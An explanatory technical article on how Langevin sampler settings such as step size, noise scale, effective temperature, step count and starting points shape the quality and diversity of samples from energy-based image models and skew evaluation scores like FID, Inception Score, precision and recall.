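# How sampler settings change the quality and diversity of generative-model samples, and what this does to evaluation

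## Models, samplers and sample-based scores

A generative model is a statistical model, now nearly always a neural network, that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, and produces new ones of the same kind. Training sets the network's weights. For many kinds of model, producing an example then takes a second algorithm, the sampler, which calls the network repeatedly to build an image or a text from random numbers. The sampler's settings control how many steps it takes, how large they are, how much fresh noise it adds at each step and where it starts.

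Researchers judge generative models mostly by their samples, either by eye or with automatic scores, so the sampler's settings affect the evaluation. The same model weights can produce sharp but repetitive images with some settings and varied but often malformed images with others. Energy-based models are the clearest case to study because the model and the sampler are entirely separate, and we know in theory what a perfect sampler would return.

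### Energy-based models

An energy-based model is a function E that takes an input x, say an image, and returns a single number, the energy. Low energy means high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The partition function, Z, is the sum or integral of exp(−E(x)) over every possible input x. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, Song and Kingma (2021) stress that almost any network that maps an input to a number can serve as E, as long as Z is finite.

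Only differences in energy affect the probabilities. An image whose energy is 2 lower than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the value of Z, and adding 100 to every energy changes nothing. Because total probability is fixed, lowering the energy in one region takes probability away from everywhere else, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*.

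Computing Z exactly for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels would mean summing over about 10^7398 possible images, because each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. Estimating Z is hard too. In *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) tried to estimate it for a model of CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of that size. They used annealed importance sampling and a companion method to bracket Z between a lower and an upper estimate. After more than 300,000 chains and two days of computing, the gap between the estimates was still very large. Without Z, one cannot calculate the probability the model gives to a photograph it has not seen, which is the standard measure for evaluating statistical models.

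Exact sampling from an energy function is also infeasible. A language model that writes one word at a time can be sampled directly because it gives an explicit probability for each possible next word. An energy function can score any image but provides no procedure for generating one. Plausible images are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that generating pixels at random and keeping the low-energy results would take impractically long.

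### Langevin dynamics

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual way round the problem. It starts from an arbitrary point and moves it at random, each move depending only on the current position. The rule for the moves is such that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Much of the work on energy-based models of images uses a version called Langevin dynamics, in which one step is

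x ← x − η∇E(x) + σξ.

Here ∇E(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting a multiple of it makes the image slightly more probable. The multiplier η is the step size, ξ is fresh standard Gaussian noise drawn independently for each coordinate of x, and σ is the noise scale. OpenAI's *Implicit generation and generalization methods for energy-based models* (2019), a blog post on Du and Mordatch's work, informally describes the procedure as noisy gradient descent. The procedure doesn't require Z because log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z and log Z is the same for every x. The gradient of log p is therefore −∇E, which can be computed by backpropagation through the network.

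Without the noise, the chain would slide into a nearby energy minimum and stay there. With the right amount of noise it draws from p, and the right amount is σ² = 2η. Lai and colleagues show where the 2 comes from. Let the steps shrink until the motion is continuous, and call the strength of the noise s. The density ρ of a cloud of moving points then obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρ∇log p) + (s²/2)Δρ.

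The first term on the right gathers points into probable regions, and the second spreads them out. If the points already follow p, the first term equals −Δp, so the two terms cancel only when s² = 2. The noise added over a step of length η has variance s²η, so its variance must be 2η. With any other ratio of noise variance to step length, the chain converges to a different distribution, roughly the model at a higher or lower temperature.

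Papers scale the two terms differently. Song and Kingma and *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) multiply the gradient by ε²/2 and the noise by ε. In their statement of the method, Du and Mordatch multiply the gradient by λ/2 and use noise with variance λ. Lai and colleagues multiply the gradient by η and the noise by √(2η). These all describe the same sampler, but a "step size of 0.01" means η = 0.00005 in the first notation, 0.005 in the second and 0.01 in the third. From here on, η and σ are the two multipliers in the formula above, and other papers' settings are converted to match.

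### The model distribution and the sampler distribution

The energy function E alone determines the model distribution p. The samples follow the sampler distribution q, which is the distribution of x after the last step of the chain. Besides E, q depends on the number of steps, the step size, the noise scale and the distribution of starting points. With matched noise and some regularity conditions on E, q approaches p as the number of steps goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. The number of steps has to grow faster than the step size shrinks, or the chain never gets far from its starting point.

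A one-dimensional example shows the size of the errors. If E(x) = x²/2, p is the standard normal distribution, which has variance 1. With matched noise, the step becomes x ← (1 − η)x + √(2η)ξ, and the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − η/2). This is about 1.05 for η = 0.1, which is close enough for most purposes, but 2 for η = 1. From η = 2 upwards, the variance grows without limit. Stopping too early also leaves an error, because the samples still depend on where the chains started. With η = 0.1, chains that start at x = 10 still average about 3.5 after ten steps, and take around sixty to lose nearly all trace of their starting point. The Metropolis–Hastings correction, an extra accept-or-reject test after each step, would remove the step-size error but not the error from stopping too early. Most authors leave the test out when their steps are small, according to *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based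 Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*.

Images are much harder to sample than a bell curve, because their probability is concentrated in many separate regions, called modes, with high energy in between. A chain moves between modes, or mixes, only when the noise happens to carry it over a barrier. Lai and colleagues compare this to exploring a rugged landscape of distant valleys by small local moves, and they warn that the crossing times become prohibitive as the dimension grows. A chain can therefore look settled while the mode it is in still depends on where it started.

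In practice, samplers usually stay far from the limit. When training on CIFAR-10, Du and Mordatch ran 60 steps per sample, with a step size of 10 and noise of standard deviation 0.005. Noise matched to that step size would have been hundreds of times larger and would have obscured the image, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Much larger models are still sampled with mismatched noise. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) tunes step size and noise scale independently and calls the result an "efficient but biased sampler".

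The size of the bias is hard to determine. In *Learning the Stein Discrepancy for Training and Evaluating Energy-Based Models without Sampling*, Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2020) note that after finitely many steps q can be arbitrarily far from p, and that the gap depends on both the model and the sampler's settings. Two models can therefore have different errors even with the same sampler and settings, and subtracting one score from the other may not cancel them.

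### Quality, diversity and the scores

A good set of samples has both quality and diversity. Quality means that each sample looks like a real example, and diversity means that the set covers the variety of the data. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) illustrates the difference with three imaginary models. Model A's samples are close to real data and cover it well. Model B's samples also cover all of the data, but many of them look unlike anything real. Model C's samples are all realistic, but they miss much of the data. Model A is the best, and whether B or C comes second depends on what the samples are for.

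The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) puts both properties into one number. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and recorded the activations of its last pooling layer. To each of the two clouds of features they fitted a Gaussian, with mean m and covariance C for the generated images and m_r and C_r for the real ones. Then

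FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^(1/2)).

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means the two Gaussians are identical. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula reduces to (m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

FID is arguably still the most widely used score, but it has well-known weaknesses. It depends on the number of samples. *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (2026) found that scoring 25,000 images instead of 50,000 raised FID by 0.66 on average, a real difference when good models score between 2 and 4. It also depends on the reference data. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that on widely dispersed datasets FID can get worse while the samples get better. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning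 Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists several replacements, including features from DINOv2, a newer vision network, in place of Inception's, and distances that don't make the Gaussian assumption.

The Inception Score (IS) is older and uses the classifier's labels. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, wanted the classifier to be confident about each image and the labels to vary across the set. Write c(y|x) for the probability that the classifier gives to label y for image x, and c(y) for its average over all the generated images. Then

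IS = exp( average over x of Σ_y c(y|x) log[c(y|x) / c(y)] ).

A higher Inception Score (IS) is better. The score is 1 when the classifier gives every image the same label probabilities, and it reaches its maximum, the number of classes, when the classifier is certain about every image and all classes appear equally often. The formula uses no real images, a drawback that Heusel and colleagues pointed out, so a generator that repeatedly produced one perfect picture per class would get the maximum score. Du and Mordatch urged others to compare models by FID alone because, they argued, Langevin dynamics converges to energy minima that artificially inflate IS. If they are right, a high IS for a model sampled this way is partly due to the sampler.

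*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) replaces a single score with two, using terms borrowed from classification. Precision is the share of the generated distribution that lies within the real one, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the generated one covers. If the data have two equally common modes and the generator produces only one, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. If the data have one mode and the generator adds a spurious second that is equally common, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. A symmetric score such as FID does not distinguish these two failures. Sajjadi and colleagues confirmed this on real images, using five of CIFAR-10's ten classes as the reference set. A set missing one of the five classes and a set with an added class from outside the five had similar FIDs but sharply different precision and recall.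 IS generally kept rising as they added more outside classes.

Their method returns a curve of precision–recall pairs, because two distributions can overlap and still assign different probabilities to the region where they overlap. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) proposed a simpler version that returns a single pair. It converts 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images to feature vectors, then draws a ball around each real vector that reaches to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated vectors.

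They tested the measure on StyleGAN, a network that turns a random code into a picture of a face in a single pass. They compared four versions that differed in training time and in truncation, a setting that pulls each random code towards the average code. One version made good faces with limited variety. Another made more varied faces, but nearly all were visibly damaged. The two versions had almost equal FID scores but clearly different precision.

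A second test is more relevant here because it held the trained generator fixed and changed only the truncation. At full truncation, precision was high and recall was zero. As Kynkäänniemi and colleagues relaxed the truncation, precision fell and recall rose. The same weights therefore produced a range of precision and recall values, and any single pair of values describes the weights and the truncation setting together.

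The same holds for every score above, since each is computed from samples and the samples come from q. Lee and colleagues report an FID of 3.82 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That score is for their network combined with 60 Langevin steps at a particular step size and noise scale, although they had trained the network with 40 steps. Only q matters to someone who just wants pictures from that exact set-up. But people also use energy functions directly, for instance to flag inputs unlike the training data or to combine two models by adding their energies, and those uses depend on whether p is accurate.

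Readers of a results table usually want to know about the model's distribution p, but sample scores measure q, the distribution the sampler produces. A bad FID may come from a bad energy function, or from chains that stopped before reaching the regions where a good energy function puts its probability. A good FID doesn't prove that p is accurate either. Grathwohl and colleagues observe that models trained with approximate MCMC can produce high-quality samples even though their density doesn't match the data. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) notes more generally that generative models can have excellent likelihoods and poor samples, or the reverse.

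## Step size and noise scale

Practitioners often choose an image sampler's step size η and noise scale σ separately. When σ² differs from 2η, the chain converges to a distribution other than p. For small steps, that distribution is approximately proportional to p^(2η/σ²).

### Effective temperature

Define T = σ²/(2η). With the noise strength expressed through T, the Fokker–Planck equation from the previous section becomes

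∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇E) + TΔρ.

If a cloud of points has a density ρ proportional to exp(−E/T), that density stays the same as the points move. Its gradient is ∇ρ = −ρ∇E/T, so the last term, TΔρ, equals −∇·(ρ∇E) and cancels the first. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Vempala and Wibisono, 2019) gives the argument for T = 1, where the limit is p itself, and proves that the continuous motion brings any other starting distribution steadily closer to p.

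The number T is called the effective temperature because, in physics, the same formula describes particles in a fluid at temperature T. The update for energy E, with multipliers η and σ, is identical to a correctly matched update for the energy E/T with step size ηT. A sampler with mismatched noise is therefore a sound sampler for a different model, whose density is p raised to the power 1/T and renormalised. An image whose energy is 2 lower than another's is 7.4 times as probable at T = 1 and about 3,000 times as probable at T = 0.25.

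Because T depends on a ratio, changing one multiplier alone changes the temperature. Halving the step size η with σ fixed doubles T, so keeping the temperature the same requires also dividing σ by √2. Rescaling the pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] changes η and σ but not T, so T is the better number for comparing papers.

Suppose E has two wells of equal width, one deeper than the other by 1. At T = 1, the deeper well holds 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 73% of the probability and the shallower one 27%. At T = 0.25, dividing by T multiplies the energy difference by four, and the shares become 98% and 2%. If the data are also split 73 to 27, a sampler at T = 0.25 draws only 2% of its samples from the well that holds 27% of the data, although every image it returns may look fine.

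The probability of a well also depends on its width. If the shallower well is three times as wide, it holds 52% of the probability at T = 1 but only 5% at T = 0.25, so cooling moves probability from wide wells to deep ones. For images made of 3,072 numbers, a well that is 1% wider in every direction has about e³⁰ times the volume, enough to offset an energy gap of 30 at T = 1. At T = 0.01, the same gap has the effect of a gap of 3,000 at T = 1, so the extra volume makes almost no difference.

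The effect on real images depends on which images have the lowest energy. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) turned an image classifier into an energy-based model called JEM, using −log Σ exp(output) over the class outputs as the energy. When they ranked samples from their CIFAR-10 model by probability, the top 100 were all cars. Within each class, the most probable images had a centred object on a white background, and the least probable had colourful backgrounds such as forest. They did not vary the temperature, but a colder converged sampler for this model should produce more cars on white backgrounds.

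Du and Mordatch varied the noise when sampling from their trained models. With a little noise, the chains passed through a large and varied set of poor images, then settled into a small set of good ones. With more noise, the chains moved slowly between different images and gave a more diverse set, but the images were worse. Du and Mordatch compromised by starting from stored samples and using slightly more noise than in training. They describe this trade-off only in words, without scores at each noise level.

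Samples drawn at very low temperatures aren't always realistic, though. Du and Mordatch found that long sampling runs gave over-saturated colours, and attributed this to high-probability modes full of texture and strong colour. They saw similar saturation in low-temperature samples from Glow, a generative model that doesn't use Langevin dynamics.

### The error from large steps

The formula exp(−E/T) assumes small steps. To see what larger ones do, take a Gaussian well, E(x) = x²/(2s²), which extends the earlier bell-curve example to any width s and any noise scale. Its gradient is x/s², so the update is

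x ← (1 − η/s²)x + σξ.

Once the variance v has settled, one more step must leave it unchanged, which requires v = (1 − η/s²)²v + σ². Solving for v gives

v = T·s² / (1 − η/(2s²)).

The correct variance is s². The factor T is the temperature error, and the denominator is the discretisation error, which comes from replacing continuous motion with finite jumps. Smaller steps at constant T bring the denominator towards 1 but do not change the temperature error. Running the chain for longer removes neither error. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this point for the discretisation error.

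The two errors have opposite signs when T is below 1, so they can cancel. With s = 1 and η = 0.1, a temperature of 0.95 gives a variance of exactly 1. But at a given step size, each temperature corrects only one width. According to *Diffusion Removes Langevin's Conditioning Dependence* (2026), a matched chain on a Gaussian with variance λ in some direction settles at λ/(1 − η/(2λ)) in that direction, which is the formula above with T = 1. If a Gaussian has variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a chain with η = 0.01 makes the variance about 0.5% too large in the wide direction and doubles it in the narrow one. Lowering T to 0.5 corrects the narrow direction but leaves the wide one with about half its true variance.

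Reducing η to 0.001 at T = 1 cuts the error in the narrow direction to about 5%, but the chain then needs roughly a thousand steps to remove most of the influence of its starting position in the wide direction. Chok (2026) explains in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers* that a single step size has to suit the narrowest direction, which slows movement along the widest one. He recommends rescaling the directions to similar widths where possible, but warns that this may be computationally impractical above about 1,000 dimensions; a CIFAR-10 image has about 3,000.

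A common rule of thumb sets the noise scale of a matched sampler close to the data's standard deviation in the narrowest direction. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* uses this rule to get σ ≈ 0.015 for 32 by 32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s in that direction, the rule gives a step size of η = s²/2. The sampler moves faster than it would with a smaller step, but the variance of its samples in that direction is a third too large.

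How much such errors matter depends on what is measured. Vempala and Wibisono calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, between the Gaussian target and the limit of the matched sampler. This divergence grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. With s = 1 and η = 0.1, it is 0.0007 for one coordinate and about 2 for 3,072 coordinates, although each coordinate's variance is only 5% too large. However, *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) argues that the step size may not have to be very small even in high dimensions if the quantities of interest depend on only a few coordinates at a time. It is not clear that scores for whole images are such quantities.

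### The Metropolis–Hastings correction

The standard remedy for the discretisation error treats each Langevin step as a proposal that the sampler may refuse. From the current point x, it proposes a point x′ in the usual way and moves there with probability min(1, A), where

A = exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · g(x′→x) / g(x→x′).

Here g(a→b) is the probability density of a Langevin step from a to b. If a move is rejected, the chain stays at x, which counts as another sample. The first factor favours moves to lower energy, and the second compensates for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than the other. The partition function cancels, so the test needs only energies and gradients. With the test, the long-run flow from x to x′ equals the flow back, so the chain preserves exactly the distribution p at any step size.

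Chok separates four errors that people often confuse: chains that have not yet settled, the random error of a finite sample, discretisation bias and numerical instability. The accept-reject correction removes only the discretisation bias, and turns instability into rejected moves. Chok doesn't list a wrong temperature as an error because he always matches the noise scale to the step size. The correction would remove that error too, since it works for any proposal with a known density.

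For the samplers in many image papers, however, the test would refuse nearly every move. Suppose the gradient is about the same at both ends of a step, and let D = η‖∇E(x)‖² be the energy drop due to the gradient part. Then, apart from a random term that averages zero,

log A ≈ −D(1/T − 1).

At T = 1 the right-hand side is zero and the sampler accepts most small steps. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that a matched Langevin step nearly preserves the target, so the test has only a small correction to make. At JEM's temperature, T = 0.00005, a step that lowers the energy by 1 would have an acceptance probability of about e^(−20,000). The chain can easily move downhill, but with so little noise it has essentially no chance of proposing the reverse step.

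The usual reason for leaving out the accept/reject test, that it hardly matters when steps are small, applies only when the noise is matched to the step size. Many image samplers take large steps with very little noise, and there the test would reject so many moves that the chain would stop moving. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* did include the test when checking where its trained models' samples ended up after long runs.

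Chok thinks it is reasonable to omit the correction when the extra computation outweighs the harm from the bias, for example in very large models or early exploratory work. He advises repeating the run at several small step sizes to see whether the conclusions change. In these runs, σ has to shrink with √η, or the temperature will change along with the step size. The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme is an improvement that takes less computation than the correction. It replaces each step's noise with the average of the current and previous noise vectors. In the Gaussian example with matched noise, it makes the variance exactly right at every stable step size.

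### Temperatures of published samplers

Du and Mordatch state the matched update in their main text, but their training algorithm sets the noise scale independently of the gradient step. They advise keeping the noise fixed at 0.005 and tuning the step size for each problem, with values of 10 to 100 working well. This amounts to tuning the temperature T, since raising the step size from 10 to 100 at fixed noise makes T ten times smaller.

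Grathwohl and colleagues also departed from the matched ratio because, they write, matched noise overwhelms the gradient when steps are large enough to be useful. JEM's step size of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 on pixels that range from −1 to 1. They used 0.01 instead, and acknowledge that the result is no longer a valid MCMC sampler for the model.

In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how the noise scale affects images sampled from energy-based models. For these models, they used networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. They report that noise matched to the step size led to "catastrophically degraded sample quality", and that the best noise scale was around 0.01.

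The table shows the temperatures that follow from the published settings.

| Sampler | η | σ | Steps per run | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.00000125 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues, JEM | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| Wang and colleagues, network trained with labels | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.00005 |
| Wang and colleagues, larger network trained without labels | 7 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
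| *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, short-run model | 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, convergent model | 0.00011 | 0.015 | 500 | 1 |

Five of the six samplers run at temperatures at least 20,000 times lower than that of the model they nominally sample. For a Gaussian well, the average energy above the minimum is T/2 per dimension when steps are small. In 3,072 dimensions, the total is 1,536 at T = 1 and 0.08 at JEM's temperature. A converged chain at that temperature would return little besides samples very close to energy minima.

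These temperatures are nominal. Du and Mordatch, like Grathwohl and colleagues, multiply the gradient by half the step size in their main text. If their stated step sizes still have to be halved, η is half the value in the table and T is twice as high. Du and Mordatch also clip each component of the gradient at 0.01, which limits a pixel's movement to 0.1 per step. Wang and colleagues mention rescaling the gradient, and for the network trained with labels they keep each image within a fixed distance of its starting point. With any of these changes, the chain no longer follows the gradient of E exactly, so exp(−E/T) describes its limiting distribution only roughly.

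Wang and colleagues' result is also narrow, because they varied the noise at a fixed step size and so tried matched noise only with very large steps. They showed that matched noise is unusable when the sampler takes only a few dozen such steps. With σ = 0.01, a temperature of 1 requires η = 0.00005, and a chain would need 400,000 steps of that size to match the total step length of 20 steps at η = 1. The last row of the table shows that T = 1 can work for images when the steps are small and the model is trained using the same sampler settings, since the long-run samples there were realistic.

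Wang and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, which is computed without the real data. Sampled at T = 0, their larger network trained without labels scored 9.61 on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 9.46 they list for a well-known diffusion model. But its FID was 40.25, much worse than the diffusion model's 3.17. The researchers suspect that flaws in local detail explain the mismatch between the two scores. A noise scale that maximises the Inception Score need not bring the samples closer to the data, or to p.

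The scale of the energy may also be arbitrary. When Du and Mordatch estimated likelihoods, they tried a range of temperatures and chose the one that made the model's likelihood highest. This treats E as correct only up to a multiplier, which leaves no particular reason to sample at T = 1. The computed temperatures still show how far each sampler departs from exp(−E), but not how far it departs from the best model one could build from the same network.

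A very low T doesn't prove that a short-run sample set lacks diversity, because T describes a converged chain and most of these chains are short. For example, if chains in the Gaussian well with s = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 0.00005 start with variance 1, their variance after ten steps is still 0.12, roughly what a converged chain would have at a temperature 2,000 times higher. Almost all of that variance comes from the starting points. The same is likely true of JEM images that start from fresh noise. Over 20 steps, the injected noise alone adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.045 per pixel, compared with 0.58 for the random starting image.

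### Cooling during sampling

A sampler can also change its temperature on purpose. In *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-Scale Denoising Score Matching*, Li, Sommer and Chen (2019) trained an energy function by adding noise of many strengths to real images and training the energy's gradient to point back towards the clean ones. This required no Langevin sampling. To generate images, they used simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature, where chains cross barriers easily, and cools gradually so that the chains settle in low-energy regions.

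Their update multiplies the gradient by ε²/2 and the noise by ε√T, so the T they set is the effective temperature defined above. They kept ε at 0.02, which makes η = 0.0002, and lowered T from 100 during the run, which reduced the noise scale from its initial 0.2. A CIFAR-10 run took 2,700 steps. In this model, a settled sample at temperature T looks roughly like a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1√T. At T = 100 the standard deviation is 1, and the noise hides most of the image. At T = 1 it is 0.1, and the noise is still visible, so they finished with one noise-free gradient step to clean up the image.

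The average energy of Li and colleagues' samples fell in proportion to the temperature, as expected if the chains stay close to equilibrium while they cool. This makes T more informative here than for a 20-step run. But cooling schedules with a theoretical guarantee are far too slow to use, and Li and colleagues tuned theirs for sample quality on CIFAR-10. Their FID of 31.7 on that dataset therefore reflects the schedule and the final cleaning step as well as the energy function. Score-based models also reduce noise on a schedule, but they switch between several learned distributions as the noise falls, whereas Li and colleagues cool a single one.

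Samples drawn with annealing still missed some modes. Li and colleagues trained a model on images that combined three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. They found 966 of these in 8,000 samples. They report that the model assigned low energy to all the modes it learned, and they attribute the failure to reach some of them to the Langevin sampler.

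## Number of steps and starting point

Li and colleagues ran long, slowly cooled chains that still missed some modes. Most image samplers take far fewer steps, so their samples depend heavily on where each chain starts and when it stops.

### From noise to a few images

A Gaussian with one narrow and one wide direction shows why there is a best time to stop a cold chain. Suppose the model's standard deviation s is 0.1 in the narrow direction and 1 in the wide one. The chains start from noise with standard deviation 1 in both directions, and the sampler adds no further noise (T = 0). With η = 0.005, each step multiplies the spread of the chains by 1 − η/s², which is 0.5 in the narrow direction and 0.995 in the wide one. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the FID formula directly to the two coordinates.

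| Steps | Narrow spread (correct: 0.1) | Wide spread (correct: 1) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.985 | 0.001 |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

After three steps, the samples almost match the model, even though all the chains will eventually end at a single point. In images, the narrow directions are roughly the constraints that every realistic picture obeys, such as clean edges, and the wide directions are the ways realistic pictures differ. A low-temperature chain therefore removes visible noise quickly, then slowly eliminates the differences between samples.

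Du and Mordatch saw this sequence in their low-noise chains. As sampling continued, much of the background typically disappeared, leaving a single object in the centre. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) report in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model* that the chains always converge to a fixed image.

OpenAI's blog post on Du and Mordatch's work seems to contradict this. It describes "sharp, diverse samples" from long runs and coarser, less diverse ones from short runs. The paper's timings are consistent with the blog post. Du and Mordatch took 3 hours to generate the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for their scores, and note that about 0.2 hours would be enough if one accepted less diversity. The blog post is compatible with the earlier account if the long runs used more noise, so that the chains kept finding new images. Du and Mordatch give no scores for the faster runs, so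 it is unclear how much the other 2.8 hours increased diversity.

Very long runs can also damage the images. Du and Mordatch reported saturated colours, and Nijkamp, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *MCMC Should Mix*, show a long chain stuck in an over-saturated mode. The energy function was trained with short chains, which do little to correct the energy in places that only long chains reach.

### Step count and step size in a current model

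Lee and colleagues measured how the step count affects a much stronger model, their Transformer Energy-Based Model (TEM). TEM works on 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures compressed to 4,096 numbers each, and a separate decoder turns the result back into pixels. The sampler uses η = 500 and σ = 0.05, and training used 40 steps. Lee and colleagues kept the weights of their largest network fixed and varied only the sampler.

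They show two chains, one for a snail and one for a lemon, from pure noise to step 120. At step 40 the coarse structure is in place but some noise remains. After that the pictures become sharper and more typical of their class. The scores for whole sets of samples show what this costs (precision and recall follow Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' kind of measure):

| Steps | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
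|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 106.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 176.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 221.1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

FID is best at 60 steps, but recall has already fallen by then. Between 40 and 60 steps, FID halves because the gain in realism outweighs the loss of coverage, so FID alone would not reveal that loss. From 60 to 80 steps, the loss outweighs the gain and FID gets worse. The Inception Score continues to rise as Lee and colleagues extend the chains towards 120 steps, so choosing the number of steps by Inception Score alone would favour longer chains despite their worse FID.

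The lost diversity is probably within classes. Lee and colleagues draw a class label at random for each chain, so a set of 50,000 samples should contain all 1,000 classes however long the chains run. But the range of poses, backgrounds and varieties within a class can shrink. The random labels also keep the mix of classes roughly constant, so most of the rise in the Inception Score must come from higher classifier confidence on individual images. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that samples concentrate on high-density modes.

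They also kept the chains at 40 steps and raised the step size η from 500 to 1,500 with the noise σ fixed. The Inception Score again rose while diversity fell. Tripling η alone cuts the effective temperature T to a third, from 0.0000025 to about 0.00000083. It also triples the total step length from 20,000 to 60,000, the same as taking 120 steps at the original size. Larger steps therefore both lengthen the descent and lower the temperature of the chain's limiting distribution, whereas extra steps only lengthen the descent. Also raising σ by a factor of √3, to about 0.087, would have kept T constant and separated the two effects.

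Extra computing time reduces diversity in this model, unlike in Du and Mordatch's timings, where it increased it. Each TEM step requires one pass through the network to get the energy and another, with about as much computation, to get its gradient. At 60 steps, 50,000 images take about an hour on one H200 data-centre graphics processor, so 80 steps should take about a third longer and give a set with less coverage and a worse FID.

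The step counts in the table also exclude steps inherited from earlier chains. Only the first 5,000 chains in an evaluation start from Gaussian noise. Every later chain starts from a stored state that an earlier chain reached at its 40th step, usually with a new class label. If the store holds 16,000 states, as it did in training, an average image in a set of 50,000 has gone through about 100 earlier steps in addition to its own 60. The comparison between 40, 60 and 80 steps is still fair, because the sampler stores the 40-step state in every case. But the FID of 3.82 was measured using this whole procedure, and 60 steps from fresh noise could give a different score.

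### Starting from noise

Suppose chains never cross from one mode to another. Each chain then ends in the mode whose basin it started in, where a basin is the set of points from which chains slide down into that mode. The share of samples in mode j is

w_j ≈ ∫_{B_j} p₀(x) dx,

where B_j is the basin and p₀ is the distribution of starting points. The energy function affects this share only by setting the boundaries of the basins. Take the two equally wide wells from the previous section, whose correct shares are 73% and 27%. If the starting noise covers both basins evenly, half the chains end in each well. The temperature makes no difference to this split as long as it is too low for crossings, although a converged chain at T = 0.25 would put 98% of its samples in the deeper well.

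Du and Mordatch argue that uniform starting noise makes all modes equally likely to be explored, even if the chains do not mix. This would be true only if the noise fell into every basin equally often, which their training method doesn't ensure. Equal visits would also be wrong for a model whose modes have unequal probabilities. As evidence that the samples follow the model, they report that generated and training images have similar energy distributions. This is a weak test of diversity, because samples that missed half the modes could have the same energy distribution as samples that covered them all.

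### Starting from data

When chains start at real examples, the data determine the share of samples in each mode. Koehler and Vuong (2023), in *Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score*, proved that this can give accurate samples even when the chains never mix. They assume that the data come from a mixture of K single-peaked distributions and that the learned estimate of ∇log p is accurate on average over the data. The sampler picks a training example at random, runs matched Langevin dynamics from it, and stops after a moderate time. With enough examples, small enough steps and a sufficiently accurate gradient, the distribution of the samples gets arbitrarily close to the true one.

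The proof depends on how much the peaks overlap. If two peaks overlap a lot, chains mix between them quickly. If they barely overlap, a chain behaves for a long time as if only its own peak existed. Its position stops depending on which example it started from, but it stays in the same peak, so each peak's share of the samples matches its share of the starting examples. Intermediate cases require grouping the peaks into well-connected clusters.

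In a one-dimensional simulation, Koehler and Vuong started chains from 40 examples of a two-peaked distribution, with η = 0.01 and a learned gradient. At step zero the samples were the 40 examples themselves. After 200 steps they fitted the true distribution well, but in the long run they fitted badly again, because a gradient learned this way can give separate peaks the wrong relative weights. A second simulation used 32 dimensions and two peaks whose centres were 12 units apart. At moderate times each chain had spread out within its own peak, but later some chains crossed a region where the true density is tiny. The learned gradient is unreliable there because the region contains almost no examples, so stopping early also helps by keeping chains out of it.

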